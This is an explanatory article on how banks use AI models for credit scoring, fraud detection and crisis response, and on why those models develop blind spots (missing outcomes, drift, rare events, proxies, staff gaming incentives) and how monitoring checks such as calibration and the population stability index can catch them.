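# Human oversight of AI in bank risk assessment and crisis management

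## How banks use AI to judge risk and manage crises

Banks earn income by taking risks that they must first estimate. A borrower may not repay, a payment may be fraudulent, or depositors may withdraw cash faster than the bank can raise it. Banks have used statistical models to make many of these estimates for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) extends that practice. The term covers models that learn patterns from past data, systems that write text, and systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Most large banks in Europe now use AI in some form. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people check these systems, overrule them and, if necessary, switch them off.

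### From a loan application to a decision

Suppose a customer applies for a one-year personal loan of €10,000. On the application form, the customer gives their income, employment and rent. The bank adds its own records of the customer's account and usually a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from many lenders. Software converts all this into a row of numbers for the model to use as inputs.

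The model uses those inputs to calculate a probability of default, the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period, usually a year. Developers build the model from thousands of earlier loans whose outcomes the bank knows. The traditional method, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Newer models combine many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. They can pick up combinations that a simple weighted sum misses. For example, a high income may count for less when it is irregular. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter article, describes tree-based models as the main type in both credit scoring and fraud detection at the banks studied. Those banks use neural networks, which pass the inputs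 through layers of weighted sums, mainly for fraud detection. Many lenders convert the probability of default into a credit score, where a higher number means a safer borrower.

The bank still has to decide how much risk it will accept, and it does so by setting a threshold. Say it earns €600 after funding costs if the customer repays and loses €6,000 if the customer defaults. With a probability of default p, the loan makes money on average when (1 − p) × 600 is greater than p × 6,000, which holds for any p below about 9.1%. The model puts this applicant at 4%, so the loan passes, with an average gain of €336. But if the applicant's real chance of default is 12%, the same loan loses €192 on average, and nothing in the score would warn the lender. (Real thresholds also reflect capital requirements, operating costs and consumer law.)

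Some lenders decide applications by the threshold alone. Others send borderline or large applications to a loan officer, who may accept the AI's recommendation or override it by making a different decision.

Monitoring starts once the bank has made a loan. Analysts compare the model's predicted default rate with the actual rate, which takes twelve months for a twelve-month probability. They also look for drift, which is a change after training in the data the model receives or in the relation between those data and the outcome. Analysts have no outcomes for rejected applicants, because the bank cannot observe whether they would have repaid.

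### Other risks that banks model

Fraud detection works similarly but much faster. A model scores each payment or login as it happens, and a score above a threshold triggers an alert or blocks the transaction. Models that detect money laundering look for patterns across many transactions and accounts, such as a new company that receives dozens of small transfers and sends the total abroad the same day. An investigator then decides whether the pattern has an innocent explanation. In both cases, a lower threshold catches more crime but also flags more honest customers for investigation.

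Early-warning models cover borrowers who already have a loan. A company whose account balance shrinks every month and who starts paying its suppliers late may be heading for default well before it misses an instalment. An alert at that point gives the bank time to talk to the company, change the terms or reduce its exposure.

Market risk is the chance of loss when the prices of bonds, shares or currencies move. Liquidity risk is the chance that a bank cannot meet withdrawals and other payments when they fall due, even if its assets are worth more than its debts. Banks use models to estimate how much value a portfolio could lose on a bad day, or how much cash depositors will take out next week. Less is publicly known about AI in these two areas because European supervisors have concentrated on credit scoring and fraud detection.

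### Kinds of AI and kinds of human control

The systems described so far are predictive models, which turn data into an estimate that people can later compare with what happened. Generative AI produces text or other content. It can use a company's accounts and correspondence to draft a credit memo, the document in which a lending team argues for or against a loan. No later event proves a memo right or wrong as a whole, so a reviewer has to check its statements one by one. An AI agent chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as opening records, requesting a missing document or starting a payment. An agent can therefore act on an error before anyone has seen it.

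Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, compared this progression with the history of electronic trading. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he described technology that first supplies inputs to human decisions, then works beside people as a co-pilot, and finally acts as an agent on their behalf. He warned that the harm from weak controls rises steeply across these stages, and he wanted banks to settle controls and accountability before moving to each new one.

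A human in the loop approves each output or action before it takes effect, as when a loan officer must sign before the bank releases the money. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Banks accept this looser arrangement for card fraud because a shop's terminal waits only a few seconds for an answer, and no bank could employ enough people to approve every purchase in that time. The drawback is that a mistaken block takes effect first, and someone has to notice it afterwards.

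### How much AI banks use

The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, which it calls significant institutions, and collects data from them each year on new technology. Singh and colleagues used data from 107 of these banks for 2023 and 110 for 2024, and reported a strong increase in AI use, including for credit scoring and fraud detection. Pedro Machado (2026), an ECB representative on its Supervisory Board, said in his speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI in some form. In the autumn of 2026, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, gave a figure of nearly nine in ten for generative AI alone, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. She added that most current uses involve limited autonomy.

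Such totals depend on what counts as AI, and Singh and colleagues point out that nobody has yet settled whether logistic regression falls under the EU's AI Act. The totals are also a poor measure of how much a bank relies on AI, because they count a bank that uses a chatbot to search its own policies the same as one that uses AI to price loans. Machado found that most of the recent spread of generative AI was in IT operations, legal and document work, and front-line uses such as customer support.

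For a closer view, the ECB held workshops with 13 banks from nine European countries between May and August 2025. Each meeting lasted three to four hours, and the banks had the questions beforehand. Ten of the 13 used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) gives the results in anonymous form:

- AI models supported human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans, which banks "sometimes" automated according to one slide and "often" according to another.
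- Fraud models ran in real time and passed alerts to expert investigators.
- No bank used generative AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, the banks cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness.
- No bank allowed self-learning after deployment. A model's internal settings stayed fixed until staff changed them.
- Few banks had explicit fallback procedures for a failure of the AI in fraud detection.

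The ban on self-learning makes a model easier to audit, because the version that scores customers is the one reviewers tested. But it also prevents the model from adapting when borrowers or fraudsters change their behaviour, so the bank depends on its staff to notice the change and retrain the model.

All of the banks kept people involved somewhere, but they understood "human in the loop" differently. The ECB found that in some cases banks used the phrase to mean only explaining a credit decision to a customer who asked. This does not meet the definition given above, because the decision has already taken effect. In fraud detection, too, human involvement sometimes meant only a check after the event, for instance when a client complained.

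Singh and colleagues warn that the workshop findings "should not be generalised for the entire sector". The ECB chose the 13 banks from those that had already reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection, and it recorded their own accounts without a supervisory assessment. The workshops covered most of the large euro area banks that were using AI for credit scoring at the time, but a minority of those using it to detect fraud. The ECB puts the ten credit-scoring banks at about 67% of the significant institutions with such a system in production, and the ten fraud-detection banks at about 26%, which implies totals of roughly 15 and 38 institutions.

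The newest UK evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the country's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others that responded, 86% reported using AI, compared with 75% in the previous round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions against reading the gap as simple growth, since both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

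The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown, in which one firm can appear on several rows:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone in part, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
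| Start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 46% deserves more attention than the 2% because an agent that acts within fixed rules needs no approval for each action. Nearly half of these firms therefore already have some agents with at most a human on the loop. The agents' tasks are mostly modest, and office productivity and coding are the most common. For each of the sensitive tasks DIGIT lists, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes, no more than 9% of firms had agents or planned to have them within the coming year.

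The ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary. The summary also reports a gap in understanding that is directly relevant to oversight, with 77% of firms relying on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Checks before launch were common, but DIGIT reports that ongoing monitoring and periodic review were each in place at only about half of the firms.

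FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft surveyed 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 76% of banks expect AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031, and that 82% of the leaders say their organisations already use generative AI for decision-making. SAS and Microsoft sell AI products to banks, and "decision-making" can mean anything from a loan approval to a summary that someone reads before a meeting, so the figures are better evidence of what bank leaders expect than of what their systems do today.

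### The stages of a crisis

Banks make lending decisions one at a time and can usually reconsider them, but a crisis gives them less opportunity to do so. Crisis management has five stages: detect, escalate, decide, act and recover. A bank facing a run on deposits goes through all of them.

If a rumour about losses spreads and business customers begin to move their money elsewhere, detection means recognising that withdrawals are unusually high. A predictive model that forecasts daily withdrawals can help by giving staff a normal figure to compare with the actual one. In a cyberattack or a wave of fraud, detection would start from alerts on logins or payments.

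Banks use escalation triggers, which are levels fixed in advance at which a matter must go to a named senior person with the authority to respond. A trigger might be withdrawals of 3% of deposits in one day. Software can calculate the figure and send the message, and generative AI can draft the accompanying summary, but neither helps if the bank has not decided who receives the message. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA, in its 2026 review of AI practice, found firms that had deployed AI tools before establishing governance and had no clear route for raising risks when they emerged.

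Executives then have to choose a response, such as borrowing from the central bank, selling bonds at a loss, or holding back new lending. Models can estimate how many days the bank's cash would last under each choice, and generative AI can turn the estimates into a briefing with options. The executives need to know which parts of that briefing a person has checked.

When the bank acts, treasury staff sell the bonds and move the collateral. An agent could place the same orders within minutes, but few firms appear ready to allow it, judging by the UK figures. Fraud is the exception, because automatic blocks already take effect before a person decides.

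Recovery covers the return to normal service and the inquiry into what went wrong. Banks already use generative AI to support the management of IT incidents, according to Machado. But the AI itself may fail, so the bank needs a fallback, which is a tested way to carry on a task when the AI system is switched off or unavailable. The FCA expects firms to maintain such fallbacks and to stress-test their AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. Access to AI models can also end suddenly. Lagarde recounted that a US export-control directive in June 2026 led the provider of two advanced models to suspend access, which abruptly cut off users in Europe. Access to one model returned only weeks later, and access to the other remained restricted, The Brussels Times reported.

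### Three lines of defence and the blind spot

Banks control risk through three lines of defence. The first is the business that takes the risk, in this case the lending department, which is responsible for its own decisions. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which check the first. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two did their jobs. For an AI system, much of this work concerns model risk, the chance of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or used incorrectly.

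AI fits awkwardly into this division because IT staff, data scientists and the lending business may each own part of the same system. Machado described such fragmented ownership as a continuing concern for supervisors, and Singh and colleagues thought the way the second and third lines oversee AI might need to be developed further.

Even a clear division of duties can fail if every line relies on the same performance report. A blind spot is a class of cases that an AI system gets wrong without its usual performance reports revealing the error. For example, a bank might have 20,000 personal loans and a model that predicts a 3% default rate, or 600 defaults. Suppose 400 of the borrowers earn their living through delivery apps. The model predicts 3% for them too, or 12 defaults, but 48 of them default, a rate of 12%. If the model is right about everyone else, total defaults come to 636, and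 the annual report shows a default rate of 3.2% against a forecast of 3.0%. Most readers would take that difference for ordinary variation. The report would have to separate the delivery workers from the other borrowers to show that they defaulted at four times the predicted rate.

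## Why AI risk models miss some dangers

The delivery workers' defaults were hard to spot, but the bank had lent to all 400 workers and could have counted the defaults at any time. Other blind spots are harder to find because the records that would reveal them either do not exist or describe conditions that have since changed.

Predictive models develop blind spots for five main reasons: the bank never learns some outcomes, conditions change, the worst events are rare, an input stands in for something else, and people adapt to the model. Collecting more data, the usual remedy, helps with some of these problems more than others. A bank can cheaply collect more records of the kind it already has, but to get records of a kind it lacks, it may have to lend money that it expects to lose.

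### Missing outcomes

Suppose 10,000 people apply for the €10,000 loan described earlier. The bank approves 7,000 of them, with an average predicted default rate of 4%, and rejects the other 3,000. A year later, 280 of the 7,000 have defaulted, or 4%, as predicted. The model predicted a 20% default rate for 500 of the rejected applicants. Their true rate is 6%, so 30 of them would have defaulted and 470 would have repaid.

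With the same €600 gain and €6,000 loss as before, the model's forecast implies an average loss of €720 on each of these 500 loans. In fact they would have earned an average of €204 each, so the bank has given up €102,000 and refused credit to 470 people who would have repaid.

None of the bank's usual reports would reveal this. The comparison of predicted and actual defaults covers only the 7,000 approved borrowers and shows a perfect match. The test of whether defaulters had worse scores than borrowers who repaid covers the same 7,000. The drift report compares this year's applicants with last year's, so it shows no change if people like the 500 apply in similar numbers every year. The rejection report shows that the bank followed its policy by refusing people with a predicted default rate of 20%, far above its 9.1% threshold. Retraining the model does not help, because the new training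 data also come from approved borrowers.

The bank discovers the opposite mistake, underestimating risk, but loses money on the defaults. If the model had predicted a 6% default rate for 500 people whose true rate was 20%, the bank would have lent to them and seen about 100 defaults within the year instead of the expected 30.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court that detains a defendant cannot learn what that person would have done if released. The paper also cites lending research that found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate an algorithm's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

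Lenders rarely learn how much more often applicants as a whole would fall behind on payments than the customers they accept. Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including people it would normally have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, compared this group with 39,579 customers accepted in the usual way. In the random group, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the usual customers. These were very risky loans, and the gap at an ordinary bank could be quite different.

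The researchers also used the random group to check how well tests on accepted customers predict a model's performance on all applicants. One measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model's real AUC was about 0.8, and estimates from accepted customers alone were typically off by 0.12, a large error on this scale. The problem was far worse in a simulation, where tests on accepted customers put the default rate among borrowers a model approved at about 1.4%, when the true rate was about 21%.

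### Reject inference and its limits

Reject inference is the lending industry's main statistical response. Analysts estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved and use the estimates to correct the training data. The methods differ in where the estimates come from, and the 500 misjudged applicants show how much that matters:

- The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. It would record 470 people who would have repaid as bad borrowers.
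- Hard cutoff augmentation scores the rejected applicants with a model trained on accepted ones, and labels everyone above a set score as a defaulter. If the existing model does the scoring, its mistake about the 500 goes straight back into the training data.
- Parcelling groups rejected applicants by score and assigns each group a default rate, usually higher than the rate for accepted borrowers with similar scores. For the 500, a higher rate would move the estimate further from the truth.
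- Reweighting gives more importance to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected ones. This helps only if the bank has lent to some people like the 500.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways of correcting the training data, and only four ranked better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. Labelling them all as defaulters came last and cut the AUC from 0.80 to 0.67. The researchers' own method did best, with an AUC of 0.82. It adds only rejected applicants who are not too different from accepted ones and about whom a simple model is confident. This reduced the share of bad loans among approvals from 23.9% to 22.1%. Three of the researchers worked for Monedo at the time, but the team still called reject inference a difficult problem with modest potential. An earlier paper, *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), reviewed the empirical studies of reweighting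 and found no significant improvement in any of them.

The Monedo researchers gained much more from changing how they tested models than from changing how they trained them. They added rejected applicants to the test group, drew random outcomes for them according to their existing scores, repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. This cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. For an average loan of $375, they estimated that better testing added about $29 in profit and better training added $3, assuming the lender loses half the amount owed when a borrower defaults. But the method still starts from the existing scores. It would still treat the 500 applicants as 20% risks, so it is better at correcting the overall estimate of a model's performance than at finding a particular group whose risk is misjudged.

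Reject inference is fairly safe when the recorded data fully explain who was rejected, as when software makes every decision by the same score. But if loan officers also reject people for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt, rejected and accepted applicants with identical records may carry different risks. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls this the most relevant situation in practice, and points out that the inference then rests entirely on expert judgement and that nobody can test whether it is appropriate.

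More records from the same lending policy cannot show how rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made to the US online lender LendingClub in 2012. Of these, 180,903 had a recorded credit score below 660, the lender's minimum, and none led to a loan, so the data contain no repayment outcomes for this group.

Mansouri proposes instead that the bank state how wrong its estimate could be. The bank sets a limit on how far the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) may differ between hidden and observed cases that look the same on paper. The model's reference estimate for the 500 applicants is a 20% default rate, or odds of one to four. If the bank allows the true odds to be up to twice or half as large, the default rate could be between 11% and 33%. The whole range is above the lending threshold,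 so the rejections still look right. The bank would have to allow a factor of nearly four before the range included the real figure of 6%, and it cannot work out from its lending records which factor to choose.

The choice of model can also depend on applicants whose outcomes the lender never sees. On LendingClub's issued loans, Mansouri found that one of three candidate models had the smallest errors in the worst 5% of cases. When he estimated the same measure for all applicants, that model ranked last. He acknowledges that the second estimate extrapolates to people who never received loans, so it is better evidence that the ranking is fragile than that the new ranking is correct. A lender can't learn how such people repay without obtaining outcomes for them, which is the argument for approving a few applicants at random.

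### Changed conditions

A model can also fail for borrowers whose outcomes the bank does observe, if conditions change after training. Researchers call this drift and distinguish data drift, where the mix of applicants changes, from concept drift, where applicants look the same but repay differently. For example, a restaurant worker earning €3,000 a month may become more likely to default if restaurant jobs become less secure.

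In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of them said that the Covid pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020). The paper gives the likely reason as large movements in the economy, including rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which forced banks to recalibrate traditional models as well. Banks reported only whether each effect was positive or negative, small or large, so the survey does not show how many loans they misjudged or how important the affected models were to them.

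Forbearance, in which a lender lets a borrower postpone payments, can make a default model less accurate. A borrower who loses a job and stops paying with the lender's permission may not count as a defaulter, so the records can contain many people who lost their income but apparently did not default. If a bank retrains its model on data from a forbearance period without correcting for this, the additional data could make the model worse by causing it to underestimate how much unemployment raises the risk of default.

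A falling default rate can hide the same kind of change. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) examined US lending after the 2008 financial crisis. The raw default rate fell because banks had tightened their standards and were lending to people with better records. Meanwhile, the weaker economy had made any given borrower riskier. Among borrowers with a FICO score (a widely used US credit score) below 706, the older model predicted that 2.4% would default in 2010, but 2.77% did, a difference of 37 defaults per 10,000 loans.

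One remedy is to give the model economic data, such as the unemployment rate. Accounting rules and supervisory stress tests already require lenders to link expected losses to economic scenarios. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) compared two ways of supplying economic data to a credit model and found that they had opposite effects under crisis conditions. A bank that tried only one would have no way of knowing this. *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction* (2026) combines several models with different weights, because the best model for one period may not be the best for the next. This protects a bank against relying on the wrong model, but all of the models still learn from past loans.

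Ordinary testing tends to miss the effect of changing conditions. Developers often train a model on a random selection of loans and test it on the rest. Both groups come from the same period, so the test cannot show how well the model will perform in the next one. *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, repeats an earlier warning that common validation practice can overstate future accuracy, and that models then fail soon after launch. Training the model on older loans and testing it on newer ones is fairer, but this still covers only changes that have already happened.

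A bank can correct this kind of blind spot by retraining its model on new data, but those data take time to arrive. If a shock hits in March, the bank will not know the twelve-month default rate on its April loans until the following April. In the meantime, it is lending based on a relationship that no longer holds. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* therefore called for more continuous monitoring and validation than one-off tests provide.

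### Rare events

Suppose a bank has made 300 loans to small hotels and none has defaulted. If the true default rate were 1% and defaults were independent of each other, the chance of seeing no defaults would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank's record is therefore compatible with a default rate of nearly 1%. With 3,000 loans and no defaults, the same reasoning would give an upper limit of about 0.1%, so more lending does reduce the uncertainty.

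But hotels do not fail independently, as the pandemic showed. If a shock bad enough to close most of them has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, a 15-year record has a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) of containing no such shock. In that case, it makes no difference whether the bank made 300 loans or 300,000, because they all come from years without one. The bank needs longer records, evidence from other countries, or scenarios based on its staff's judgement.

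Reports of average accuracy make rare errors harder to see. Mansouri measured the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. In one experiment on LendingClub loans with known outcomes, tree-based models had an average error of about 0.135, but the average over the worst 5% of loans was about 0.86. A model makes an error that large when it predicts a 7% chance of default and the borrower defaults. A useless forecast of 50% for every loan would score 0.25 on both measures. Some large errors are unavoidable, because 7 of every 100 borrowers with an accurate 7% forecast default. Large errors become a blind spot when they are concentrated in one class of borrower.

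Missing outcomes and rare events can also occur together, and Mansouri's simulations separate their effects. When he increased the sample from 1,000 cases to 100,000, the width of the guaranteed range for the average error in the worst quarter of cases fell from 0.61 to 0.15. No sample from the same source, however large, could have brought it below about 0.09, because that much of the uncertainty came from the missing outcomes.

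### Stand-in variables

Many inputs to a credit model are proxies, which matter only because they accompany something else. A long time at the same address, for example, may predict repayment because people with steady jobs move less often. If a town's largest employer closes, thousands of residents may lose their income without moving. The model still raises their scores for stability they no longer have. A statistical report from before the closure would have shown that the input predicted repayment well.

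Proxies can also reproduce differences by race or sex even when a model uses neither as an input. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives three US examples: postcodes correlate with race because of segregation, some employment sectors are mostly male or mostly female, and education correlates with social status.

This also undermines a simple fairness test, in which an analyst changes only the applicant's recorded race or sex and checks whether the score changes. If the model does not use that trait directly, the score will stay the same, even if the applicant's postcode affects it. The paper instead matches people from different groups who have comparable finances, so that it compares people who could exist. It does not claim that this proves what caused a difference in treatment.

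A model's predictions can also be accurate overall but wrong for groups that differ in a protected trait. Suppose a model predicts a 5% default rate for 2,000 borrowers, half from each of two groups. In the first group 30 people default, and in the second 70. The total is 100, or 5%, so the overall figures show no error. Yet the bank has overstated the risk of the first group, whose members may pay too much or be refused, and understated the risk of the second. The bank can discover this only if it knows which group each borrower belongs to.

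*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, dealt with such errors by using risk scores that took group membership into account. The auditors used these scores only to estimate outcomes, not to make lending decisions. They also report that US courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal lending outcomes and have required a manifest relationship to creditworthiness.

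More records of the same kind would only help the bank measure the link between postcode and default more precisely. The bank needs different information about each borrower. Recent income or employment data can replace a proxy such as postcode with something closer to the cause of default. Where the law allows the bank to hold data on protected traits, it can use them to test results for each group.

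### People who adapt to the model

AI risk models can miss dangers because borrowers, fraudsters and bank employees can change their behaviour in response to a model or the rules around it. For example, criminals who learn that a bank reviews transfers above €1,000 can send €950. The best-documented cases in lending involve the banks' own staff. Those cases concern ordinary statistical models and predate the current generation of AI, but people can respond in the same way to any type of model.

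*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a pilot scheme at one of the largest US commercial banks. Until 2005, the bank paid all its small-business loan officers in New England a fixed salary. It then cut salaries by 20% for about half of them and added a bonus to encourage them to find new customers. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. As a safeguard, the bank excluded officers from the scheme if later reviews found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

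After a merger, the bank still had two personnel systems, and only staff in one of them received the new bonus. The assignment was not strictly random, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in the year before the bonus was introduced. Their data cover more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 loan officers over two years.

The number of new loans rose by 31% and the average loan grew by 15%. Applications did not increase significantly, but the officers approved a larger share of them. In the bonus group, 17.4% of loans exceeded the amount the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5% elsewhere. The default rate rose by 24%, from 4.2% to 5.2%.

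The researchers built a default model from the 2004 loans, using credit scores, loan amounts and collateral, to approximate the predictions the bank could have made. The predicted default rate of approved loans barely changed under the bonus. The model's predictions were still related to actual defaults in 2005 for officers on a fixed salary, but no longer for officers on the bonus.

Part of the explanation is soft information, such as what an officer learns by interviewing the owner and asking awkward questions about the accounts. Suppose 100 applicants have the same good credit score, and 6 of them would default. After interviews, a careful officer turns away 10, including 3 of the future defaulters. The bank lends to the other 90 and 3 default, so a model trained on those loans links the score to a default rate of 3.3%. If officers then stop acting on what they hear in interviews, the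 bank lends to all 100 and 6 default. The model underestimates the risk because it was trained only on loans that officers had approved after interviews. The evidence from the pilot fits this account. Under the bonus, external credit scores had nearly twice as much influence on approvals, while the influence of the officers' own risk ratings fell to roughly zero.

The other part of the problem was loan size. The model still worked for loans within the range the bank had previously made, but it failed for unusually large ones. It had no data on loans that large, so it had to extrapolate.

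The bank's risk division checked the results every month and reported at the beginning of 2006 that defaults were higher than expected. Management then abandoned the bonus. Actual defaults had revealed the problem about a year after the scheme began, when the extra loans were already on the books.

Staff can also adapt by changing the inputs. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a setting in which recorded information alone determined whether an applicant qualified, and the bank paid officers by volume. Officers increasingly re-entered applications until they passed the cut-off. Applications with more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were manipulating the information. With no discretion over the decision itself, they used their discretion over data entry instead. The bank could have detected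 this by counting attempts per application, but not from a report on the model's decisions.

Risk models can fail across an entire market when lenders change how they work. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, used data on US subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, a period in which lenders increasingly packaged their loans into securities and sold them. Lenders who expected to sell a loan had less reason to gather soft information about the borrower, which the application form didn't contain. A default model fitted to the earlier years then predicted too few defaults in the later ones, above all for borrowers with little documentation, low credit scores and small down payments, for whom soft information mattered most.

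More data from the earlier years would only have given a more precise estimate of the old relationship. Retraining a model on data from after the change can restore its accuracy, as it does after an economic shock, but people can then adapt to the new model too. If the New England bank had kept its bonus and retrained its model on the 2005 loans, the predictions would have reflected the officers' new habits only until management changed the formula again.

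## How monitoring finds what a model misses

The New England bank discovered its lending problem by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, which took about a year. A bank can detect changes sooner by checking the data before a model uses them and the scores as the model produces them. But these earlier checks are indirect, and often don't show whether a change matters.

| Check | What it can detect | When the result is available | What it misses |
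|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of inputs | Records that never reach the model | Same day | Complete records with wrong contents |
| Drift in inputs and scores | A changed mix of customers | Days or weeks | Customers who look the same but now default more often |
| Ranking of risk | A model that no longer separates good borrowers from bad | After outcomes arrive | Predictions that are all too low or all too high |
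| Calibration | A wrong level of predicted default | After outcomes arrive | Errors that cancel out between groups |
| Results by segment | Errors concentrated in one group | After outcomes arrive, and later still for small groups | Groups that the bank's data do not identify |
| Second model | Cases on which two models disagree | Same day | Errors that both models share |

The wait for outcomes depends on the type of risk. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a range of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve.

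### Completeness of inputs

A model can only score the records it receives. To check that nothing is missing, staff can count each type of payment in the bank's ledger and compare the totals with what the monitoring system received. If the ledger contains 1,000,000 payments and the system received 940,000, someone has to find out why it didn't receive the other 60,000.

Loan applications need a similar check for blank fields. Suppose a credit bureau's data feed fails overnight and the software replaces each missing count of past defaults with a zero. The next morning, every applicant who has defaulted before looks safer than they are. A daily count of missing values would catch this, provided the bank does it before the software fills the gaps. Singh and colleagues report that only a few of the 13 banks at the ECB's workshops said they effectively applied data management standards to their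 AI models.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a far larger gap. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other charges. The bank and its US parent company agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The bank's monitoring software applied fixed rules, called scenarios, which raised an alert when activity met set conditions, so this was not an AI failure.

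The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, says that automated monitoring did not screen 92% of the bank's transactions by number, or 74% by value, between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion. The bank had excluded all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (a US network for electronic payments between banks), most cheques, and transfers between accounts at the bank. These payments carried a mix of lower and higher risks, so the $18.3 trillion is not a measure of crime. The three laundering networks that prosecutors identified moved about $670 million through the bank.

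A comparison with the ledger would have revealed the gap in a day, but some of the bank's staff already knew about it. Employees proposed monitoring the excluded transfers after a risk assessment in 2012, and again in 2019 and 2020, but managers rejected the proposals. Senior executives expected the anti-money-laundering budget to stay flat from year to year, and new rules would have cost money to build and produced more alerts to investigate.

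Even when payments reach the system, its rules may be unable to flag suspicious ones. In August 2020, TD Bank added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two existing rules for wire transfers. For personal accounts, those rules flagged only deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days. But the bank limited personal customers to $10,000 of Zelle payments in any 30 days, so the rules could flag almost no Zelle activity. Bank executives still told their regulator in 2021 that they had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. Counting the payments that reached the system would have supported that claim, so a better test is to send invented suspicious payments through it and see whether they trigger an alert.

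Someone also has to read the results. In February 2020, an internal report flagged two companies for buying $8.5 million of official bank cheques, nearly all with cash. Both belonged to one of the laundering networks. The only recipient of these reports, an executive, later said that she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives received them too.

### Drift in inputs and scores

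Once a bank knows that its data are complete, it can check whether the mix of customers has changed. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). Analysts divide scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band now with the share when they built the model:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a model has four bands:

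| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Higher risk | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| Lower risk | 30% | 35% | +0.05 | +0.154 | 0.008 |
| Lowest risk | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.127 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so rises and falls both add to the total instead of cancelling out. But the index does not show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. In this example they have moved towards the safer bands. If the actual shares were reversed, with 30% in the riskiest band and 10% in the safest, the PSI would still be 0.127.

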